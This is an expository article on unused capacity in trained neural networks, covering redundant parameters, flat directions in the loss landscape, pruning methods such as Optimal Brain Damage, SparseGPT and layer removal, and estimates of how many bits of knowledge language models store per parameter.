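# Unused capacity in trained neural networks: removable parameters, flat directions and room for more features

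## What it means for a trained network to have unused capacity

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Large language models have billions of them. The function consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. One common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron's output for a given input is called its activation, and its outgoing weights set how strongly that activation counts in the next layer.

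Training runs a network on examples, called training points, and scores each output with a loss, a number that grows with the error. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the average loss. It doesn't check whether the task needs that many parameters. In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) ask whether a trained network tends to use all its weights even when fewer would do, much as a bureaucratic job, under Parkinson's law, expands to fill the time available.

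Researchers usually test for unused capacity by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a trained network to see what changes. Pruning is a permanent form of ablation that deletes parameters, neurons or whole layers to make the network smaller.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a text being in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions. A layer of 100 neurons produces 100 activations for each input, which are the coordinates of a point in a 100-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and the further the point lies along the "French" direction, the more strongly the layer represents French. Superposition is the representation of more features than the layer has dimensions, which is possible only if some of their directions overlap. The overlap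 causes interference, which means that a feature that is present disturbs the reading of features whose directions overlap with its own.

### Three meanings of "unused"

"Unused" can mean at least three things here, and people who disagree about whether networks have spare capacity are sometimes talking about different ones.

The simplest kind of unused capacity is an idle parameter, which can be removed without changing the network's output by more than a stated tolerance on any input in a chosen collection, called the probe set. To test whether a parameter is idle, an experimenter sets it to zero, runs the network on the probe set and compares the outputs with the original ones. The result applies only to the probe set, so a weight that has no effect on English prose may still matter for Portuguese.

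How much change we tolerate matters as much. Schoots and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero, 2% of each layer at a time, until accuracy on held-out images had fallen by 5%, and called the fraction of weights that remained the network's "effective density". This standard is looser than requiring unchanged outputs, because a network's confidence in each answer can shift considerably without affecting its accuracy. The test also removes many weights together, which can change the output even when removing any one of them would not. For example, if either of two signals is enough to switch on a later neuron, deleting one has no effect, but deleting both turns the neuron off.

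A flat direction is a combined change to many parameters that leaves the outputs almost the same. It can exist in a network that has no idle parameter at all. The measurement takes a little more machinery. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the changed network's outputs and the original's:

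L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖f_θ(xᵢ) − f_θ*(xᵢ)‖²

Here θ* stands for the trained parameters, θ for the changed ones, and x₁ to xₙ for the probe set. The training loss would not be a suitable measure, because two networks can have the same average loss while making mistakes on different examples.

The behavioural loss has its minimum, zero, at the trained parameters, so its gradient there is also zero. The behavioural Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives at that point, which describe the loss's curvature. A small parameter change δ gives a loss of about ½δᵀHδ. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) explain in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* that the leading eigenvectors of H are the directions in which a small step changes the network's behaviour most. Eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero are candidates for flat directions.

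Every free direction has an eigenvalue of zero, but Bushnaq and colleagues note that not every direction with an eigenvalue of zero is free, because terms beyond the second order can change the outputs once the parameters have moved some distance. To confirm that a candidate direction is free, one has to move the parameters along it and measure the outputs again.

The count also depends on how much change one chooses to tolerate. Bushnaq and colleagues propose an "effective parameter count", which in the simplest case is the number of parameters minus the number of free directions. In general, they compute it from how fast the volume of acceptable parameter settings shrinks as the tolerance tightens. For a single parameter w with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is tiny, the count is one half at a coarse tolerance, where the w⁴ term dominates, and one at a fine tolerance, where the c²w² term dominates.

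Whether a layer has room for another feature depends first on its activations and second on its parameters. A layer has room if another property of the input could get its own direction while the existing features stayed readable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adopts a criterion that applies here. A single decoder, meaning a rule for reading feature values from the activations, must recover every feature in the set to a stated accuracy, measured as the share of the feature's variance that the decoder explains. An experimenter therefore has to add the new feature and then check that the decoder recovers both it and the old ones. Finding an unoccupied direction isn't enough. Finding a neuron that responds to several features isn't enough either, because rotating two perfectly separate features produces the same mixed responses.

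Shi and colleagues also list seven quantities called capacity, from the ratio of features to dimensions to the number of functions a layer can compute. A result about one may not apply to another. Knowing whether a network has idle parameters also isn't enough to tell whether it has room for more features. For example, a layer of two neurons, with one feature on each, can have every weight in use and still represent a third feature along a direction between the two axes, with some interference between features.

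### Two identical neurons

A very small case shows how far apart idle parameters and flat directions can be. Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons that share the same nonzero incoming weight and the same nonzero bias. They produce the same activation, h(x), on every input. Each has an output weight of 0.5, so the network computes

f(x) = 0.5 h(x) + 0.5 h(x) = h(x).

Suppose a network has two hidden neurons with the same incoming weight and bias, and each has an output weight of 0.5. The network's output depends only on the sum of the two output weights, so changing them to 0.9 and 0.1, or to 1 and 0, leaves the function unchanged. At 1 and 0, the second neuron contributes nothing and can be removed along with its incoming weight and bias. This eliminates three of the network's six parameters without changing what it computes. Testing the original neurons one at a time would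 make both seem essential, because deleting either one without adjusting the other's output weight halves the output.

The Hessian gives the same result in numbers. If a₁ and a₂ are the output weights, everything else is fixed, and h(x)² averages 1 over the probe set, the behavioural loss is (a₁ + a₂ − 1)². Removing one neuron raises the loss by 0.25. All four second derivatives equal 2, so the loss curves upward when either weight changes alone. But the eigenvalues of the matrix are 4 and 0. The eigenvalue 4 corresponds to raising both weights together, and the 0 to raising one while lowering the other by the same amount. The two output weights therefore act as one effective parameter. Testing weights one at a time uses only the diagonal of the matrix, which doesn't reveal this flat direction.

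The number of idle parameters also depends on where along this line training stopped. At 0.5 and 0.5 none of the six parameters is idle, while at 1 and 0 three are. The network computes the same function everywhere on the line, so the function alone doesn't determine how many parameters are idle.

The single-weight test is even more misleading for a pair of such neurons with output weights of 5 and −5. Their contributions cancel, so deleting both leaves the output unchanged, but deleting only one changes it drastically. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) call neurons that cancel in this way a zero group, and list them alongside duplicate groups like the earlier pair.

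For networks with one hidden layer and the S-shaped tanh curve, the full list of such cases is short. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, takes it from a 1992 theorem by Sussmann. The same function fits into fewer neurons exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- some neuron has an outgoing weight of zero;
- some neuron has an incoming weight of zero, so that it only adds a constant, which the output bias can absorb;
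- two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, in which case they merge into one neuron with the sum of their outgoing weights;
- two neurons have exactly opposite incoming weights and biases, in which case they merge with the difference.

Parameters picked at random would meet one of these conditions with probability zero. But trained parameters are not random, and parameters that nearly meet a condition would also be useful for compression. These near misses are hard to find in general. Farrugia-Roberts proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network lies within a given small distance of one that can be reduced to a given number of neurons, so no efficient method handles every case unless P = NP.

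Training can produce identical neurons, at least in small networks. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) reports an experiment in which networks of one to five hidden neurons were trained on the same two-dimensional regression target. Networks of different sizes often finished with identical losses because they computed identical functions, and the networks with surplus neurons contained at least two with equal incoming weights. Fukumizu and Amari had proved in 2000 that wherever the gradient of the loss is zero in a network with r neurons, splitting a neuron in two gives a line of zero-gradient points, all with the same loss, in the network with r + 1. These results don't establish how often near-duplicates occur in networks with billions of parameters.

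### Why it matters

Compressing a network saves memory, computing time and energy. Frankle and Carbin write in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that pruning can remove over 90% of the parameters without loss of accuracy. What can be removed depends on the kind of unused capacity. An idle parameter can be removed immediately. A flat direction saves nothing until somebody converts it into removable parameters, as in the shift from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 and 0. Room for more features doesn't make the existing network smaller, but it is relevant to whether a narrower network could hold the same features, or whether the existing one could hold more.

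Unused capacity also matters to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's weights and activations what algorithm it has learned. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the goal as reading a network the way one reads a computer program. A reader could ignore the idle parts, but would first have to identify them. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameters that play no part in the computation obscure the structure of those that do. Duplicates and zero groups can also make comparisons of activations misleading. Theiss and colleagues exhibit networks that compute exactly the same function but whose internal patterns of similarity between inputs are nearly uncorrelated, so comparing activations can show a difference where the computation has none.

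In superposition, features share parts of the network. If twenty features run through ten neurons, a single weight serves several features at once and can't be interpreted on its own. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, weights would still be hard to interpret even with a perfect list of the features, because two features that never interact on real data can have a large weight between them if both pass through the same few dimensions.

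Four positions on unused capacity recur in this literature. The first is that much of a trained network can be deleted. *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* (2026), for instance, describes deep networks as often containing far more weights than their task requires. The second, opposing position is that well-trained networks waste little, because training uses any capacity left over from the main patterns to learn further ones. The third, from Matveev and colleagues, is that the redundancy lies in combinations of parameters, so removing single weights or neurons does not reveal it. The fourth, from the line of work that began with Elhage and colleagues, is that unused capacity is room for more features, though adding them causes interference.

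## The case that much of a trained network can be removed

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla claimed that deleting half or more of the weights in a good network can leave one that works as well or better. They stressed that they had started from a state-of-the-art network, since a poor one would be easy to improve. Later work extended the claim to image classifiers with over a hundred million parameters and language models with over a hundred billion.

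In some experiments, parts of a trained network can be removed without reducing its performance. In others, performance drops after the removal, and further training restores it. During that training, the remaining weights may take over whatever the deleted ones did. The recovery therefore shows that a smaller network can do the job, but it doesn't show whether the deleted weights were doing anything.

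### Estimating the cost of a deletion

The obvious weights to delete are the smallest. But a small weight can matter a great deal if the output is sensitive to it, so Le Cun, Denker and Solla estimated the damage with a Taylor series. If E is the training error and the uᵢ are the parameters, a change δu alters the error by

δE = Σ gᵢδuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδuᵢ² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} hᵢⱼδuᵢδuⱼ + higher-order terms,

where the gᵢ are first derivatives and the hᵢⱼ second derivatives. They then made three simplifications. Training has converged, so the first derivatives are zero. The cross terms hᵢⱼ drop out, which amounts to assuming that the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate costs. The higher-order terms drop out too. Deleting weight k means setting δuₖ = −uₖ, which leaves

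sₖ = ½ hₖₖuₖ².

A weight's saliency is the estimated increase in error from deleting it, calculated as half the curvature of the error along that weight times the weight squared. Deleting a large weight can therefore add less error than deleting a small one, if the error curves much less along the large one. The full procedure is to train the network, compute the saliencies, delete the weights with the lowest saliencies, retrain and repeat.

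Le Cun and colleagues tried this on a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 free parameters. The predicted rise in error matched the actual rise for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the parameters. Beyond that, the actual error diverged from the prediction, partly because the neglected cross terms had become important. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, with almost no change in error on training or test data.

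For the two identical neurons of the previous section, the saliencies give the correct increase in loss from deleting one neuron, 0.25. For deleting both, they give 0.5, but the true increase is 1, because the saliencies ignore the cross terms.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the cross terms and let the other weights compensate. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, minimises ½δwᵀHδw, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the error, on the condition that weight q ends at zero. The solution is

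δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q, at a cost of L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq),

where e_q is a vector with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. If H has no cross terms, L_q reduces to the earlier saliency. In the two-neuron example H has no inverse, because one of its eigenvalues is zero. Hassibi and Stork's calculation in effect adds a tiny constant to the diagonal, which gets round this. The formula then puts the cost of deleting one neuron at almost nothing and raises the other's weight from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, which is the right answer.

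On three small logical benchmarks, Hassibi and Stork pruned networks from 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 while matching the original accuracy, without retraining by gradient descent. But when they deleted the smallest weight, or the one with the lowest Optimal Brain Damage saliency, from a nine-weight network that computes "exclusive or", retraining could not restore the network's ability to do the task.

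### Magnitude pruning and lottery tickets

Inverting H is impractical for a network with millions of weights. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) went back to removing weights by size in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*. They deleted every weight below a threshold, retrained the remaining weights from their current values, and repeated both steps. This cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million. The right label was missing from its top five predictions for 19.67% of images, compared with 19.73% before pruning. A larger classifier, VGG-16, shrank from 138 million parameters to 10.3 million with no loss of accuracy.

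Much of these totals comes from a few oversized layers. One layer of VGG-16 held 103 million of the network's 138 million weights, and 96% of that layer's weights could be removed. AlexNet's first layer, by contrast, kept 84% of its weights.

Much of the pruning also depended on retraining. Without retraining, Han and colleagues could remove about 50% of AlexNet's connections before accuracy suffered. Retraining let them remove another 39% or so, leaving one-ninth of the original connections. It took 173 hours, compared with 75 for the original training.

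Even if a network a tenth of the size is enough, pruned architectures usually learn badly from a fresh random start. Frankle and Carbin found an exception. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, and reset each remaining weight to its value before training. They trained this sparse network alone, and usually repeated the whole cycle several times. Their lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large random network contains a small subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that can match the full network's accuracy in at most the same number of training steps.

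On a small digit classifier, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy stayed at or above the original level until only about 3% of the weights remained. When Frankle and Carbin gave the same sparse networks new random starting values, accuracy began to drop with 21% of the weights remaining, so the starting values mattered as well as the pattern of connections.

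This strengthens the case for removal because it suggests that most weights are unnecessary even during training. But finding the ticket required training the full network first. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate tickets. If so, the surplus weights help training find a good ticket but aren't needed afterwards. Their experiments covered only two small image datasets. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability as open issues.

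### What extra width is used for

Another way to look for unused capacity is to widen a network and measure how much the new units reduce its training error. Dauphin and Bengio (2013), in *Big Neural Networks Waste Capacity*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 to 15,000 units to classify images from a set of 1.2 million. They counted how many training errors each added unit removed. This number fell by a factor of ten between 1,000 and 2,000 units. Beyond 5,000 units it was below one, which is worse than using each new unit to memorise a single misclassified image.

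Dauphin and Bengio found that training failed to exploit new units, and they suspected the cause was gradient descent, which works poorly when many units interact. They didn't remove any units from the trained networks, so their result doesn't show how many were unnecessary.

Casper, Boix and colleagues did test for that in *Frivolous Units* (2021). To understand why widening a network rarely hurts its accuracy, they distinguished two kinds of dispensable unit. A prunable unit can be removed without adjusting the rest of the network. A redundant unit's activations are a linear combination of those of other units in its layer, so it can be removed after redistributing its outgoing weights among those units.

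A unit can be redundant without being prunable, like either of the identical neurons with output weights of 5 and −5 in the previous section.

Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the standard. They measured prunability as the number of units they could ablate at random before a network changed its labels for a fifth of the test images, and redundancy as the number of dimensions in a layer beyond those needed to explain 95% of the variance in its activations. In networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each doubling of width multiplied the number of prunable units by between 3.2 and 3.9, so the prunable share grew quickly. The number of redundant units grew by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2.

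A fifth of the labels is a generous tolerance, though, and the number of units that were not prunable or not redundant also grew, only more slowly. The kind of surplus also depended on the starting weights. In one pair of sets of networks that differed only in the size of their initial weights, small weights led to more prunable units and large weights led to more redundant units. Testing only for prunable units would have made the networks with large initial weights seem to have much less spare capacity.

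Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, restricted networks during training instead of removing parts of them. They limited how strongly each layer could magnify differences between inputs and how far its weights could move from their starting values. An 18-layer image classifier kept its accuracy under surprisingly tight limits. The excess capacity here is in the range of functions the network could have learned, which doesn't imply that any of its weights can be removed.

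### How much of each weight matrix the data reaches

A weight matrix can contain unused capacity even if every entry is nonzero and every unit is active. Suppose a layer's inputs have 1,000 coordinates but, across the whole dataset, stay within a 200-dimensional subspace. The matrix's effect on the other 800 dimensions then never changes an output. Standard measures of the matrix don't detect this, because its weights in those directions are not zero.

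Garg, Koguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, turned this into a measurement. They run data through the network and record a layer's inputs X and outputs Y. A singular value decomposition, which sorts directions by how much of the data's variation they carry, gives the leading input directions and the leading output directions. If P_S and P_T are the projections onto these, they replace the weight matrix W with

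W′ = P_T W P_S.

The layer's utilised rank is the rank of W′, the number of independent directions it still acts on. The squared error in the layer's output is at most (1 − e_T)‖Y‖² + (1 − e_S)‖X‖²‖W‖², where e_S and e_T are the shares of the squared size of the inputs and outputs that lie in the kept directions. Garg and colleagues search for the smallest number of directions that lowers validation accuracy by no more than a set amount, usually 0.1 percentage points per projection. The mean layer utilisation is the utilised rank divided by the largest rank that the matrix's shape allows, averaged over layers.

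They applied this to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. For ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet, mean utilisation was 35%. Splitting its matrices into smaller factors and fine-tuning reduced the network to 48% of its original parameter count and lowered its accuracy from 80.9% to 80.7%. For the larger ViT-L/16, utilisation was 20%, and a quarter of the parameters was enough to keep accuracy at 79.5%. ViT-L/16 was less accurate than ViT-B/16 even before compression, so its extra size did not improve accuracy on this task. DeiT-Tiny, a much smaller transformer, had a utilisation of 86% and almost nothing to cut.

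Utilisation also depends on what the network learned from. ViT-B/16 reached 69% when it was pre-trained on another, larger image collection and only a new output layer was trained on ImageNet. That is twice the utilisation of the same architecture without this pre-training. Garg and colleagues call the pre-training self-supervised in some places and weakly supervised in others.

Part of the reduction also depends on retraining. A loss of 0.1 points for each of two projections per layer could add up to 10 points in a network of 50 layers, which fine-tuning then has to recover. With a tolerance ten times stricter, ViT-B/16 kept 76% of its parameters and gained 0.4 points. This more cautious estimate of its surplus is still substantial.

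### Removing single weights from language models

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to prune one in a single step. *SparseGPT* (2023) applies the idea of Optimal Brain Surgeon to one layer at a time. It deletes weights and adjusts the rest so that the layer's outputs on sample text change as little as possible. The paper reports that this removed 60% of the weights, more than 100 billion per model, from OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, then the largest openly available models. Pruning took under four and a half hours, required no retraining and raised perplexity negligibly.

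Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, where a token is a word or part of one. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

This is probably the best evidence that a large share of a language model can be removed with almost no other changes. Smaller models degrade more when larger fractions are removed. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) prunes Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and a perplexity of 5.47 on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia text. The paper compares one-step pruning with two schemes that retrain on 524 million tokens. The first scheme retrains the model after pruning. The second, which the paper introduces, removes weights gradually during retraining and scores each weight by the 1989 saliency, with a running average of squared gradients in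 place of the curvature.

| Weights removed | SparseGPT, no retraining | SparseGPT, then retraining | Gradual removal during retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 26.02 | 7.74 | 7.52 |
| 90% | 1,514 | 13.41 | 11.60 |
| 95% | 5,619 | 18.75 | 13.48 |
| 99% | numerical failure | 35.53 | 19.67 |

Without retraining, removing 70% of the weights badly damages the model, and removing 90% makes it useless. After retraining, even a model that has lost 99% of its weights still predicts text to some extent. But all of these removals increase the loss, by about 0.32 per token at 70%, where the best perplexity is 7.52, and by about 0.90 at 95%.

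The fraction of a network that can be removed also depends on how much retraining is allowed. With 95% removed, Jang and colleagues got a perplexity of 24.34 after retraining on 67 million tokens and 13.48 after 524 million, though the larger set of tokens came from a different text collection.

Pruning harmed other abilities more than its effect on perplexity would suggest. Qwen3-8B answered 76% of a set of easy science questions correctly with 70% of its weights removed, 51% with 95% removed and 42% with 99% removed. Performance on arithmetic word problems and open-ended factual questions also fell, most of all when the largest fractions of weights were removed. Jang and colleagues add that their sparse models only narrowly beat ordinary small models with a similar number of parameters. At these extremes, the pruned models seem to retain only a little more from the large model than a small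 model could have learned by itself.

When half of a network's weights are removed, the pruning method seems to matter little. *OPTIMA* (2025) compares several one-step methods for choosing which weights of Llama-3.1-8B to remove and correcting the rest. Those based on SparseGPT and Thanos, another pruning method, all give perplexities between 9.27 and 9.35.

### Removing whole layers

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it:

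x⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ˡ⁾ + f(x⁽ˡ⁾).

If a layer adds little to its input, the next layer receives almost the same input when that layer is removed. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this to choose which layers to delete. They measured the angle between the vector that enters a block of layers and the vector that leaves it, and removed the block with the smallest angle. They then "healed" the model by fine-tuning a small set of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens.

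As more layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed roughly level and then fell abruptly to chance. The drop came when 45% to 55% of layers had been removed from the Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral-7B and about 20% from the Qwen models. Healing changed these thresholds only slightly, so for this test many layers could be removed without it.

Without healing, the loss on text prediction jumped to the level of random guessing at about the same pruning fractions as the test scores. With healing, however, it rose slowly and steadily with every layer removed. Mathematical reasoning also got worse with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter more for this kind of computation than for stored knowledge. A good score on one test can thus hide damage elsewhere, a problem discussed in "When a removal counts as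 harmless".

Their method may have picked the wrong layers. To find the best choice for moderate amounts of pruning, *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried every combination of two-layer groups, about 53,000 pruned models in all. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, removing the best eight raised perplexity from 13.7 to 33.6. In Qwen3-14B, which has 40, removing the best eight raised it from 15.0 to 23.1. A better choice of two-layer groups can't lower these figures much, so these models don't have eight layers to spare for predicting text.

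A much simpler operation can partly replace some of these models' layers. Su and colleagues fitted a linear map to imitate each run of deleted layers and folded it into the weights of the layer before, so the repair added no parameters and needed no gradient training. With the layers whose deletion worked best under this repair, perplexity was 22.2 for the Llama model and 19.1 for the Qwen model. In a 27-billion-parameter model, removing 16 of the 64 layers, chosen by a search that took the repair into account, raised perplexity from 10.1 to 13.3.

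The enumeration also showed the effect of the cross terms on a larger scale. Outside a few critical layers, removing two nearby layers together did more damage than the two separate removals combined, an effect that faded over a distance of three to six layers. Without repair, the best way to remove eight or more layers was therefore to spread them out. Removing a single contiguous block, as Gromov and colleagues do, gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher than the best choice. Repair with a linear map compensated for much of this interaction, and a single block was then often the best choice or close to it.

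Further training reduces such differences. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares two methods of choosing which layers to delete from Llama-3-8B. With 25% of the model removed, the two methods performed about equally well after the pruned models were trained further on each benchmark's own training questions, but with 50% removed, one method was consistently better.

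### Whether retraining restores or rebuilds

Comparing a pruned network with one of the same size trained from random weights can show how much the pruned network benefits from the original network's training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama architecture. They trained it on 200 billion tokens, pruned half of it in several ways, and retrained each pruned network on 50 billion more. The comparison networks had the same pruned architectures but started from random weights. One set was trained on only the 50 billion retraining tokens, and another on all 250 billion.

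The pruned networks outperformed the networks trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens in every case. With half of the layers removed, the pruned network had a perplexity of 9.41, compared with 10.77 for the network trained from scratch. The remaining weights therefore kept something useful from the original network. But the network trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens reached 9.01, so longer training more than made up for the lack of inherited weights.

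Deleting single weights gave a different result. With one common method, the pruned network reached a perplexity of 8.37 and an average accuracy of 68.1% on eight benchmarks, against 8.57 and 67.2% for the comparison network trained on 250 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues conclude that individual weights hold knowledge that extra data doesn't fully replace, whereas extra data can erase the advantage of coarser pruning. Their results don't fully support this distinction, because two of their four methods for removing larger parts also outperformed the long-trained comparison networks, and one of the two had the lowest perplexity of any pruned network, 7.97.

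The advantage shrank as they removed more layers. When they kept only two of the 32 layers, which removed about 81% of the parameters, the pruned network did about as well as one trained from random weights on the same 50 billion tokens. At that point retraining was rebuilding the network almost from scratch, so its final performance is very little evidence of whether the deleted layers had been unused.

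## The case that well-trained networks leave little unused

Well-trained networks may have little spare capacity because training puts leftover parameters to use. Suppose a language model learns a good general algorithm that needs only half of its parameters. Internet text always contains more to predict, so training can lower the loss further by using the other half to learn the next most useful pattern, and then the one after that. If no general pattern is within reach, the remaining parameters can memorise particular facts. On this view, a well-trained model has some unused parameters, but not many. An experiment finding that most of a network can be removed would mean that either the network was undertrained or the experimenters had a low standard for "no loss" in performance.

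Frankle and Carbin conjecture that large networks train well because they contain more candidate lottery tickets. If so, extra size gives training more chances to find a solution, but the solution itself can stay small. The part of the network that is needed should then be about as large in a wide network as in a narrow one, and the removable share should climb towards 100% as networks grow. If training instead uses all the capacity available, the needed part should grow with the network.

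### How the working part grows with width

Schoots and colleagues tested these predictions with their measure of effective density, the share of weights that remains when deleting the smallest ones has reduced accuracy by 5%. They didn't retrain between deletions because they wanted to measure the size of the solution the network had learned, and retraining could have produced a smaller one. Their null hypothesis was that the number of surviving weights doesn't depend on width.

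They trained fully connected networks to read handwritten digits. They also trained two kinds of network to sort small photographs into ten classes: convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over the image, and residual networks, in which blocks of layers add their output to their input. They trained one version of the convolutional networks with the optimiser Adam and another with Adagrad. The table shows the mean percentage of weights that survived, with the percentage predicted by the null hypothesis in brackets.

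| Width relative to standard | Fully connected | Convolutional, Adam | Convolutional, Adagrad | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70.6 (100) | 77.8 (100) | 55.8 (100) | 55.0 (100) |
| 0.5 | 50.7 (91.0) | 54.0 (100) | 32.1 (96.7) | 53.1 (98.6) |
| 1 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 39.0 (19.5) | 36.4 (11.0) | 29.5 (7.5) | 54.4 (26.4) |
| 5 | 32.2 (6.0) | not trained | not trained | not trained |

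The null hypothesis is badly wrong. In the fully connected networks, the number of weights left after pruning rises from about 17,000 at the smallest width to about 620,000 at the largest. Even after pruning, the widest network has more weights than the unpruned network at twice the standard width, which has 592,400.

Schoots and colleagues describe the removable proportion as largely invariant to size. That fits the residual networks very well but the fully connected ones less well, since the removable share of the fully connected networks rose from 29% to 68% as they grew. The part that couldn't be removed grew about 37-fold while the network grew 81-fold, so the larger networks used only part of the added capacity. Even the smallest fully connected network, with fewer than half as many parameters as training examples, could lose around 30% of its weights.

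Another difficulty for the argument is that Schoots and colleagues stopped training every fully connected network at the same loss, 0.2. The widest network used 37 times as many weights as the narrowest to reach that loss. It had spread the same job over more weights, and it's not clear that it had learned anything extra. Digit reading is also a poor test of whether training moves on to the next useful thing, because a classifier that gets nearly every digit right has little left to learn.

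A network may spread out like this because weights that start small stay small and unimportant, which would fix the removable share from the beginning. Schoots and colleagues compared the smallest 40% of weights before and after training. In the convolutional layers of the networks trained with Adam, the two groups overlapped much more than expected by chance, so the starting values may matter there. In the first layer of the widest fully connected networks, they overlapped much less than expected by chance, which counts against this explanation for those networks.

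They also tested whether wide networks compute something different from narrow ones by comparing which validation images each network got right. The widest fully connected networks resembled one another and the narrowest varied a lot, but the convolutional networks showed no clear pattern by width. A third idea, that different units do different jobs in wider networks, remains open. There may also be a purely combinatorial effect. A network has far more subnetworks of about half its size than much smaller or larger ones, so a process that found a working subnetwork at random would most often find one of about half the network's size.

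The measured densities are probably too high, because deleting weights by size removes some small ones that are crucial and keeps some large ones that aren't. A better choice of deletions would leave fewer weights. Schoots and colleagues also trained without weight decay, a common technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Without it, weights that the network doesn't need can stay large, and deletion by size may miss them. However, they note that another group's pruning of three OPT language models, with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, gave densities consistent with theirs.

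### Turning recall into bits

A different approach is to measure how much information the parameters hold. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so naming one of 200 equally likely cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. If an experimenter chooses the city at random, a network can't infer it from anything else it has learned, so it can predict the city better than chance only if it has stored information about it.

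Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies of up to 20 million people. Each had a random name and a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Together with the pronoun, these attributes carry 47.6 bits per person. If N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million) and S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes, their estimate of the stored information comes to

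N(log₂ N₀ − ℓ_name) + N(log₂ S₀ − ℓ_value) bits,

where the two ℓ terms are the model's average losses on names and attributes, in bits. The formula gives partial credit. A model that has narrowed a birth city from 200 equally likely candidates to 50 has saved two bits of loss and counts as having stored two bits.

For example, suppose a model has learned ten million biographies perfectly. Each name contributes log₂(160/10) = 4 bits and each set of attributes contributes 47.6 bits, so the ten million biographies contain 516 million bits. If the model has 258 million parameters, it stores 2 bits per parameter.

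Allen-Zhu and Li found that language models can store roughly 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They trained GPT-2-style models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, showing them each fact 1,000 times in varied wording. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Whenever the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the model learned nearly all of it. Changing the depth or width made little difference, and neither did deleting the feed-forward layers, where many researchers had located a transformer's factual memory.

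The figure rises with a different kind of data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token then carries 11 bits and a sequence 704. A model that assigns high probability to a sequence makes it possible to encode that sequence in fewer bits, namely −log₂ p(x). The saving is what the model has memorised:

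memorised bits = 704N − Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ),

summed over the N sequences in the dataset. As Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset, this total rose and then levelled off. They took the highest total for each model as its capacity. Across models of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, it came to about 3.6 bits per parameter.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured the same quantity in another family of transformers, using random labels as the data, and gives 0.78 or 0.83 bits per parameter, depending on how one fits the line. These models were tiny (the smallest held about 5,000 bits). The three estimates differ by a factor of more than four, but the kind of data, the architecture and the training also differ, so I don't expect a single constant to emerge.

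### Whether a given model has reached the ceiling

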